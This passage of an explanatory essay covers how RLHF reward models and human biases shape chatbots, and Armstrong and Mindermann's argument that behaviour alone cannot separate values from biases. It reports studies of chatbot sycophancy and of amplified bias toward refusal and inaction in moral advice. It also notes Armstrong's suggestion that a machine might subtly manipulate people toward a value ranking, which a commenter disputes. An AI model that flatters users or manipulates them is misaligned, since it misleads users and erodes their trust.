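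The participants were also a narrow group. For four of the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had approval ratings of at least 99% on the platform Prolific and had passed its test for AI tasks. These criteria probably kept out careless raters, but they don't make the participants representative of chatbot users.

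Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the skews in 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers was structured, the human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the controlled pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward models' choices (0.36).

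A lean toward jargon as slight as 54.4% can make a reward model consistently prefer it. Fitted by itself, that lean gives jargon a reward of about 0.18, which is small but enough to make the answer with jargon score higher every time two answers differ in nothing else. The skew figures count how often the exaggerated version scored higher, not by how much, so they show the direction of a reward model's bias better than its strength.

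Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The skews fell for all five features, and the average gap between the reward models' skews and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This shows that training data can change the skews, but it doesn't prove that the original data caused them, because extra training could also remove a skew that the reward model had inherited from its pretrained network.

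### What optimisation does with the error

Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Without the penalty that keeps it near its earlier state (for simplicity, the pretrained model), training could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. With π₀(x) again for the pretrained model's probability of an answer x, and π(x) for the tuned model's, training maximises

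average reward − λ × Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the objective, so r(x) − λ ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging shows that π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ), as Korbak and colleagues derived.

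With only two possible answers, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the pretrained model gives each of them half the time, and raters prefer one of them 60% of the time. The reward gap at β = 1 is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The optimum then depends on λ as follows (again, the example is only an illustration):

| λ | Share of the preferred answer after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
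| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At λ = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. Dividing the reward by a smaller λ widens the gap, so at λ = 0.1 the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Raising the preferred answer's probability from 50% to 98% increases the average reward by about 0.20, which outweighs the added penalty of about 0.06.

Developers want this amplification when the 60% reflects better quality. If four in ten raters missed the better answer through inattention, the chatbot should not give the worse one 40% of the time. But the optimisation also amplifies shared errors. In the earlier example, half the raters had no view and picked the longer answer, which brought its share of the choices to 60%. The tuned chatbot would give the longer answer 98% of the time, even though 80% of the raters with an opinion preferred the shorter one.

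The same arithmetic applies if 60% of raters sincerely want one style and 40% want the other. The minority then gets the answer it likes about 2% of the time.

The protection the penalty gives depends on the pretrained model. If that model gave the favoured answer only 1% of the time, tuning would raise the share to 37% at λ = 0.1 and to about 1.5% at λ = 1. Real training also involves far more than two possible answers and may not reach the optimum. The calculation gives the direction in which tuning pushes the model, but a chatbot in use may have moved less far.

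### Agreeing with the user

The best-known habit attributed to this process is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's beliefs at the expense of a truer or better answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises earlier work in which researchers found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

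A lean in the data and a habit in the chatbot don't by themselves prove that one caused the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, and notes that it often leaves unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation method or the two together are responsible. The paper supplies a mechanism. To a first approximation, the direction in which tuning moves a chatbot depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the answers that the model gives before tuning. If each answer either agrees with the user or doesn't, that covariance is

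p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not)

where p is the share of answers that agree. So the chatbot begins to agree more if its agreeing answers score higher on average, and the change is fastest when p is near one half. A model that never agreed with a false claim would have p = 0, and no amount of reward for agreeing would move it.

In the pairs used by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, as did the reward models. That version praised the user's question and heartily endorsed the user's opinion. The commercial chat models chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. The participants were reading somebody else's opinion, so they had no stake in hearing it confirmed, and such heavy flattery may be easier to notice than subtle agreement. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these chat models to save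 money could end up with data that favors sycophancy more than human ratings would.

### Amplified biases in moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with people in four studies. The first used 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, with 285 participants from a representative American sample. The second had 474 participants. The third had 491 and used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

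People often judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Language models showed this bias more strongly than people did in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were. So a model asked about a useful job that you hate might be torn over "Do you quit?" but almost certain about "Do you stay?"

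The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. On the Reddit dilemmas, rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The models' omission bias is well described as an amplified human bias, but people barely have the bias toward "no", so the models can't simply have copied it from them.

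In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the stage of training responsible for the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version Meta had tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had tuned on the choices of participants in psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the other two did not. Maier told Dolan that efforts to match what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour had induced the biases. The abstract of an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), says only that the biases "likely" came from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

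The more careful wording is better supported, because the experiment covers a single family of models and treats chatbot tuning as one step, although tuning involves example answers, company guidelines and human comparisons. Still, the result for Centaur is striking, because training on what people chose did not produce these biases, whereas training on what people approved of in a chatbot apparently did. One possible reason is that a rater sees only one phrasing of a question at a time. Advising someone not to quit looks sensible, and so does advising someone else not to stay. Raters could notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two answers, which they are never asked to do in ordinary preference comparisons. Maier similarly concludes that rating responses is not enough to detect such biases and that developers need consistency tests from cognitive psychology.

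People tend to agree when answering surveys, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question in English increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which models' cognitive biases were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors. These results show that models have biases but don't identify the stage of training that produced them.

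Newer models behave differently. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. When someone answers "no", they may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or favouring whichever option stands in that position on the page. Huang varied these separately and scored each pull from −1 to +1:

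| Model, with reasoning off | Ordinary yes/no test | Pull of the word | Pull of the position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 does very badly on the ordinary test, but almost all of its bias concerns the answer word and its position on the page. Luna would pass the ordinary test, yet it is the most biased of any model towards approving what the question proposes, whichever labels stand for the answers. Huang found bias in every set-up tested, and release dates didn't predict which ones had more.

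When researchers take a prior from a language model by asking it questions, as Arcanjo and colleagues did with travel, the answer to a yes/no question about what people value may mostly reflect the influence of a single word. Huang found fairly good agreement (a median correlation of 0.87) between averaging graded ratings over many wordings and letting the model answer in its own words, with a second model classifying the decision.

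### Building in a human bias on purpose

Some researchers deliberately put human biases into training, drawing them from *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 is worth $60 on average, but someone who counts losses double would value it at 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = $40. People also distort probabilities and give extreme outcomes too much weight.

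*KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, applies the part about gains and losses to language models. It needs no comparisons, only a label for each answer as desirable or undesirable. The "outcome" is z, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the tuned model than under a reference model. The loss that training reduces, as *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, is in slightly simplified notation

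- for a desirable answer: w₁ × (1 − σ(b(z − z₀)))
- for an undesirable answer: w₂ × σ(b(z − z₀))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, z₀ is the reference point, b sets how steep the curve is, and w₁ and w₂ set how much each kind of answer counts. Making w₂ larger than w₁ resembles loss aversion. The S-shape means that improving an answer that is already far above the reference point brings little further benefit. In the experiments reported in *KTO*, the method did at least as well as methods that train on comparisons.

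Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add people's distortion of probability. *Online* training, in which a model keeps generating new answers and receiving scores for them, usually beats *offline* training on a fixed dataset. *Humanline* attributes this to the model's fresh answers being closer to what people imagine it might produce. The paper also proves that a common safeguard in online training, which limits how far one update can change a word's probability, is a special case of the probability distortion that prospect theory describes.

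If that is right, offline training should improve when it imitates the distortion. Liu and colleagues updated the reference model regularly instead of leaving it fixed, and limited each token's probability ratio (a token is a word or part of one) to between about 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss. On following instructions, online training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had been 1.3 to 1.6 times as successful as offline training, and these changes closed that gap. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of just over 15% for the offline baseline and roughly 25% for the new method. With one algorithm, the new method trained more than six times as fast as the online version. On mathematics, a smaller model matched online training's accuracy of about 59% while generating new answers 64 times less often.

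A human bias can therefore be useful in training, although this one works differently from the raters' preference for long answers. A reward model that has learned to favour length gives high scores to the wrong answers. Prospect-theoretic training leaves the labels or scores as they are and changes how strongly each example affects the model. If the raters preferred padding, the method would still teach the chatbot to pad, perhaps faster.

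The psychological explanation is also less certain than the results. Liu and colleagues borrow the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and assume it carries over to text, because measuring how people perceive the probability of millions of possible outputs is impractical. In the instruction experiments, a reward model scored the answers and GPT-4.1 judged the winners, so nobody checked whether people preferred those answers. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. The method also helps with mathematics, where Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human perception seems irrelevant. They suggest it may matter because people invented the language the model reasons in, but the two changes might simply make training on old data more stable.

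## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Raters who like lists because lists are useful and raters who like them by mistake give the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing more varied behaviour would not let a machine tell the two groups apart or learn people's values and biases together. Even if the machine knew everything a person would ever do, it would need a further assumption about either what the person values or how well the person pursues it.

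### Planners and compatible pairs

Their argument splits a person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person values it. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which lists what the person does in every possible situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The Boltzmann model is one example of a planner.

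A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy if

p(R) = π

which means that someone with that planner and those values would behave exactly as the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann make the machine's job as easy as they can by letting it know the whole policy from the start. It can already predict every choice, so further watching would teach it nothing. It only has to pick the right compatible pair.

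For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that maps R to π. For example, a planner that ignores its input and always returns π gives p(R) = π for every R. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

An unknown planner creates a worse ambiguity than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. If an agent always chooses optimally, an observer can narrow down its rewards by watching it in more environments. For example, if one action leads at random to any of three states, the observer can give the agent a separate action for each state and see which it chooses. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about scale and is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit the behaviour in those environments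 too.

### Cake or salad

Suppose a woman in a cafeteria always takes cake and never salad. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perverse: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |

A machine meant to please her should bring cake if the first row is right and salad if the second is. If the third is right, it doesn't matter what the machine brings.

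The second row comes from the first by reversing both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the reversed planner does with any rewards what the original would do with their opposites. Giving it the opposite rewards cancels the change:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

This works for any person in any situation. Suppose the cafeteria runs out of cake and the woman walks across town in the rain to buy some. The competent reading is that she badly wants cake, while the perverse reading is that she badly wants salad but has a planner that takes her as far from it as possible.

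A person's behaviour cannot rule out the perverse reading, in which she consistently acts against her own values, even though nobody would believe it. A machine also can't simply exclude every reading in which people act against their values, because people sometimes do. A smoker who keeps trying to quit does the opposite of what he wants, by his own standard, every time he relapses.

### The cost of a wrong guess

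Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage from acting on the wrong reward function by *regret*, the gap between the best available result and the one the machine gets:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the machine's own policy, V(π, R) is the total reward that this policy can be expected to bring under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could bring. For every policy π,

max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and all R

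In words, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

The cafeteria example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the machine orders the woman's lunch, either cake or salad, and knows only that each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst mistake is to order a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. The machine risks this if it always orders the same dish. If it orders cake with probability q, its average regret is 2q when cake is worth −1 and salad is worth 1, and 2(1 − q) when the values are reversed. The larger of these is always at least 1. Tossing a coin makes both equal to 1, so the best the machine can guarantee is an average regret of 1, half the worst possible.

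This is a worst-case bound. It means that a machine without assumptions can't be guaranteed low regret, but it doesn't show that the machine will probably go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive a corrupted version of their reward. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, one reviewer of a draft of the paper saw little new in this part and thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

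### Why simple explanations don't help

Theorems like this one pose a problem for every kind of learning. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, because some formula fits each continuation. People expect 10 because the rule that gives it is the simplest. This preference for simple hypotheses, Occam's razor, usually solves the problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not enough to separate values from biases.

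They measure the complexity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A program for any compatible pair also yields the policy, after a short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward function. Call the length of that instruction a. In the other direction, a program for the policy yields some *degenerate* pairs with very little extra code:

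- The indifferent planner always returns the policy, and every reward is 0.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- Both parts of the previous pair are reversed.

If building one of these takes b extra bits, then for every compatible pair (p, R)

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

So no explanation of a person, however good, can be more than a few bits simpler than the degenerate ones. The second degenerate pair is the main concern in practice, because it treats everything a person does as exactly what they want, including relapses and mistakes caused by misreading a price.

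Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability. If a sensible account of someone's values and biases takes 100 bits more than a degenerate one, it starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it. The two accounts predict the same behaviour, so every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds never change. If they predicted different behaviour, about a hundred observations that each favoured the sensible account 2 to 1 would be enough to cancel those odds.

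Even if the sensible pair (p, R) is the simplest of all, its reversal (−p, −R) differs from it by only a couple of minus signs, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. A difference of a few bits might still favour one pair, but not necessarily the correct one.

These claims about complexity depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every rival is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the highest reward are short. They leave what counts as short to intuition, and call the claims semi-formal. Given such a language, the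 proofs about degenerate and reversed pairs hold.

Their further claim, that a sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. They support it with examples such as anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate this effect from ordinary taste for each person and each product, which a program that only predicts purchases doesn't need to do.

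One critic replies that a sensible pair could be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If brains work by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain the true goals, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Armstrong answers that a sensible pair also specifies how biased the person is in every situation, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behaviour. Neither side has proved its case, but even if the critic is right about the degenerate pairs, that would not rule out the reversed pair.

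The critic also thinks the argument proves too much, since a physicist could construct degenerate laws of nature in the same way. The two cases differ in what people want the theory for. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on electric charge throughout their equations without changing any prediction. A machine that swaps the sign of a reward function also keeps all its predictions about the woman, but it then acts on the reversed reward and brings her salad.

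Other measures of simplicity don't seem to work any better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because degenerate pairs put almost all their complexity into one of the two. Even if the two parts must be about equally complex, a pair can meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the reward-everything trick in the rest. Rohin Shah, in an introductory note to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't show, that the complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

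### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The gap also shows up in Bayes' rule. The likelihood of the behaviour under a given reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

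Without P(p), the prior over planners, the left-hand side has no value, and the machine can't learn anything from the data.

The comparison with Hume fits some cases better than others. Whether the woman enjoys cake seems to be an ordinary fact that is hard to observe, so an observer who fails to infer it lacks evidence. The case of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, is closer to what Hume had in mind. An observer could know every fact about Joe and still have to decide whether his tendency to take the item in front counts as part of what he values.

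In both cases the machine needs beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and observation alone can't supply them.

### What a human-derived prior adds

A human-derived prior is one way to supply normative assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that psychologists report that 98% of people choose the lunch they prefer, 1% perversely choose the other one, and 1% follow a fixed habit that has nothing to do with taste and is as likely to be cake as salad. The machine starts out thinking that the woman is equally likely to prefer either dish. When she takes cake, the probability that she prefers it rises to

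0.98 + ½ × 0.01 = 98.5%

The figure is still 98.5% after a thousand more days of cake, because perverse salad-lovers and people with a cake habit would have taken cake every day too. The conclusion comes almost entirely from the psychologists' 98%. If the machine had given the three planners equal probability, the figure would have been 50% after both the first day and the thousandth.

The psychologists must have arrived at that figure by comparing what people chose with what they preferred, so they needed some way of knowing those preferences. If the psychologists asked people, they assumed that people know their own tastes and report them honestly. Wynn and colleagues made a similar assumption when they treated people's ratings of actions as the values to be learned.

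The theorem supports the case for human-derived priors, because a value learner needs a prior with more in it than simplicity and people are an obvious source. But the behaviour fits every rival prior equally well, so it can't justify the one the designer picked, and checking that prior against more human judgements would be circular. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer measurements to a designer's guess. If a designer assumed that people mostly eat what they like, the machine would have its normative assumption and would bring the woman cake.

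### Agreement about who is irrational

People seem to work out every day what others want by watching what they do, although the theorem rules out doing this from behaviour alone. They also often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share priors, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't get from observation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy those priors into a machine.

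People's agreement about why others act as they do, and what counts as rational, has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, in which people disagreed about which answers were rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change people's judgements of their own values. In the comments on Armstrong's informal version, one reader points out that markets and relationships depend on reading other people's intentions. Another replies that this works mainly because people spend their time with others like themselves.

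Agreement also isn't evidence that the shared assumptions are right. Raters who have all watched the same misleading demonstration agree with each other too.

### What people say about themselves

The theorem would still apply if the woman told the machine that she likes cake. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) explains that speech is behaviour, so her policy already includes everything she would say. One of the simplest explanations of any sentence is that the speaker is fully rational and wanted to say it, which is how most people treat a dishonest politician's promises. Adding every psychology textbook, or the behaviour of every human being, to the machine's data doesn't change this.

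Armstrong thinks it may still be possible to learn what people want. In his optimistic scenario, designers label a few examples, such as by marking a clear case of anchoring as a bias, and add general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational. These give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers and novels as information about preferences, and distinguish sincere reports from lies and exaggerations.

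In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels aren't enough because biases and preferences are too tangled up in the brain. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and closer to a taste than to hindsight bias or racial bias. A machine without a good grasp of the difference between biases and preferences would learn nothing from a psychology paper except that someone wrote it. More intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training labels were wrong or too few to settle the ambiguous cases.

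Current language models discuss anchoring fluently, which shows that they have learned how people use the word. This doesn't support the optimistic scenario over the pessimistic one, which is about cases where people haven't settled how to use the word.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose the woman takes cake herself but approves when a machine picks salad for her. If her values are the same on both occasions, the difference must come from a bias in one of them. The idea is useful, and Martin thinks it could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but it assumes that values stay constant while biases vary. Someone also has to decide which response is biased, since she may approve of salad only because it makes her look sensible.

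### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so a machine might learn more from the process that produces behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and would lose only if he held one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might love him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win.

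Alice's program could show whether she wants money or Bob, provided its labels, such as "chance of winning", mean what they appear to mean. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she seems to want Bob. Neurons don't come with labels, though, so someone would first have to establish which activity in her brain stands for winning. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

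Even if we know an agent's complete mechanism, we may not be able to tell what it values. Armstrong's informal version describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until somebody presses a switch, and then press a second button. Perhaps the agent values the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It could equally value the second button, and the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys.

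Brains contain far more structure than this agent, and some of that structure could rule out interpretations that behaviour alone cannot. But this requires an assumption about which structure counts as valuing something. Sotala made such an assumption when he gave liking more weight than wanting.

### Ruling out the absurd

Another commenter on Armstrong's informal version thinks the theorem matters little, because obvious assumptions rule out the strange pairs. He gives the example of picking up a knife that morning. He could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich, so he thinks we can reject any theory on which he wanted to stab himself.

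Armstrong agrees that rejecting any particular reward function is easy. He worries about the vast number that remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right answer by hand. The commenter objects that each example excludes a large set of reward functions at once. They eventually agree that a few obvious constraints exclude all the strange pairs in the post, but still disagree about whether such constraints would make a machine safe.

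The commenter has the stronger argument about pairs as absurd as the salad-lover who walks across town for cake. But real disputes are about smaller things, like how much of the owner's $7.12 valuation of a mug reflects attachment and how much reflects error, and the assumptions everyone finds obvious are compatible with several answers. An assumption can also seem obvious and be wrong. A third commenter considers the rule that people's actions serve their goals better than random actions would. If humanity is making some disaster more likely in ways nobody yet understands, a machine that relied on this rule might infer that people want the disaster.

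### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong responded to his own theorem by trying to write the assumptions down. His 2019 research agenda starts from *partial preferences*, which are a person's mental comparisons between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. Because partial preferences exist in people's mental models and not in their behaviour, the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Constructing a person's values from them is a normative assumption, and Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in the universe compels anyone to make it.

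People have only a few such thoughts at any moment, so the machine would also use the thoughts they would have if asked a short question. It would not use long or loaded questions, because these can create the preferences they are meant to reveal. Armstrong suggests finding out what a thought refers to by looking for variables in the brain that predict variables in the world.

The machine would then extend each partial preference to new situations, put them all on a common scale and add them up. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can change the weights. Suppose the woman's liking for cake has a weight of 3 and her concern for her health has a weight of 2, so she gets cake. She also wishes she cared more about her health. If that wish raises the weight of her health to 4, she gets salad, but if the weight rises only to 2.5, she still gets cake. Armstrong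 concedes that how much influence to give meta-preferences is somewhat arbitrary.

Armstrong's method removes errors of fact. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they mistakenly believe it would bring them happiness and respect, the machine records a wish for happiness and respect. The method doesn't remove bad values, so the ranking it produces for a bigot will be bigoted. Like preference purification, it corrects mistakes, but Armstrong doesn't claim that the finished ranking was already in the person's head. He wants an adequate ranking that avoids disasters, and he doubts that an ideal one exists.

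Commenters question several of these steps. One values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having any. This commenter therefore doubts Armstrong's proposal that standard machine learning could extend the preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agrees that machine learning can't do this yet, and says the difficulty belongs to the stage where the machine works out what thoughts refer to. The same commenter worries elsewhere that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that the scheme would lock these in before anyone had worked out how to reason well about values.

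Another commenter accepts that preferences exist only relative to some model of a person. The commenter points out that once designers have chosen the model and the procedure, there are no "actual preferences" for the machine to check its answer against. Armstrong prefers to say that people have no *consistent* preferences and that the machine looks for a good approximation to the inconsistent ones. On either description, nobody can measure how far the machine's answer is from the truth the way Bourgin and colleagues could measure errors in predicting people's choices between gambles.

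Armstrong also expects people to reject almost any ranking that a machine presents as what they really want. He suggests involving them in building it, and adds that the machine might be justified in subtly manipulating them towards the ranking if it were clearly safe. A commenter answers that people who found out would trust the machine less. Armstrong and Mindermann's formal definition of overriding someone's values, given in an appendix, offers little protection against such manipulation. It covers actions that lead people to behave badly by their own reward function, so a machine would override an irrational person's values by leaving her alone, but not by pushing her to act on them. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

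## Correcting biased data with a model of the bias

Behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, but a designer can assume a particular bias and build it into the choice model. If the assumption is right, the learner can infer a person's values from their biased choices. Evans and colleagues did this for the well-documented tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes soonest.

### Temptation and the donut store

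A common model of this tendency is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Under this model, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.2, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never switch, because the extra 30 days would shrink the value of both payments by the same factor.

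Few people are so impatient that they would take $56 today over $110 tomorrow, but weaker discounting has the same effect. Evans and colleagues divide the reward by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting. Any k above 0.1 produces the switch in this example.

Their agents walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be delicious at first and regrettable afterwards. With invented numbers and k = 1, the choice might look like this:

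| | Donut store | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival | 10 | 4 |
| Reward one step later | −6 | 6 |
| Total without discounting | 4 | 10 |
| Value from far away (8 steps to the donuts, 10 to the café) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value at the door of the donut store (2 steps to the café) | 7 | 2.8 |

An agent with these values sets off for the café but goes into the donut store it passes on the way. Evans and colleagues call this agent naive because it doesn't foresee its change of mind. A sophisticated agent does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

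The routes help the learner distinguish temptation from preference. Someone who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to take the long way to the café. The naive agent's route implies that it values the café more than the donuts, since it headed for the café, but not much more, since it didn't walk past the donut store.

This explains why the learner assigned a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the agent preferring the café, even though the agent ate donuts two times in three. The single café visit was one of these detours. A learner without discounting in its model could only treat the visit as noise, which also made its predictions of the agent's next choice very uncertain.

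The conclusion depends on treating the undiscounted total as what the agent really prefers. The detour somewhat supports that assumption, since the agent is acting to avoid temptation, like the smoker who throws away his cigarettes. Someone who takes $100 today has made no such effort, and may simply want the money now.

### Do people read the choices the same way?

To check the learner's conclusions, Evans and colleagues showed the same routes to human subjects. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of an agent's route and gave the highest ratings to those that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The subjects had already seen the agent go to the café twice, though, which made temptation easy to guess.

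In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the two routes without that background and wrote their own explanations. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each route were the same for the learner and the subjects. Both rated temptation below an ordinary preference and below a false belief, such as not knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

The third experiment used the donut case. Of 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a majority that matches the learner's 59%, but it is 27 people against 23. They give a margin of ±7 percentage points, but the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives about ±14, so the result is consistent with an even split. They also compare a share of people with one learner's degree of confidence, and the two could agree by accident. The experiments show that people look for temptation and false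 beliefs behind a choice instead of assuming that someone likes best what they pick most often, but not that people are right to do so. Evans and colleagues name finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

### Learning the bias from data

A designer who assumes the wrong bias can cause a machine to do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A machine that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

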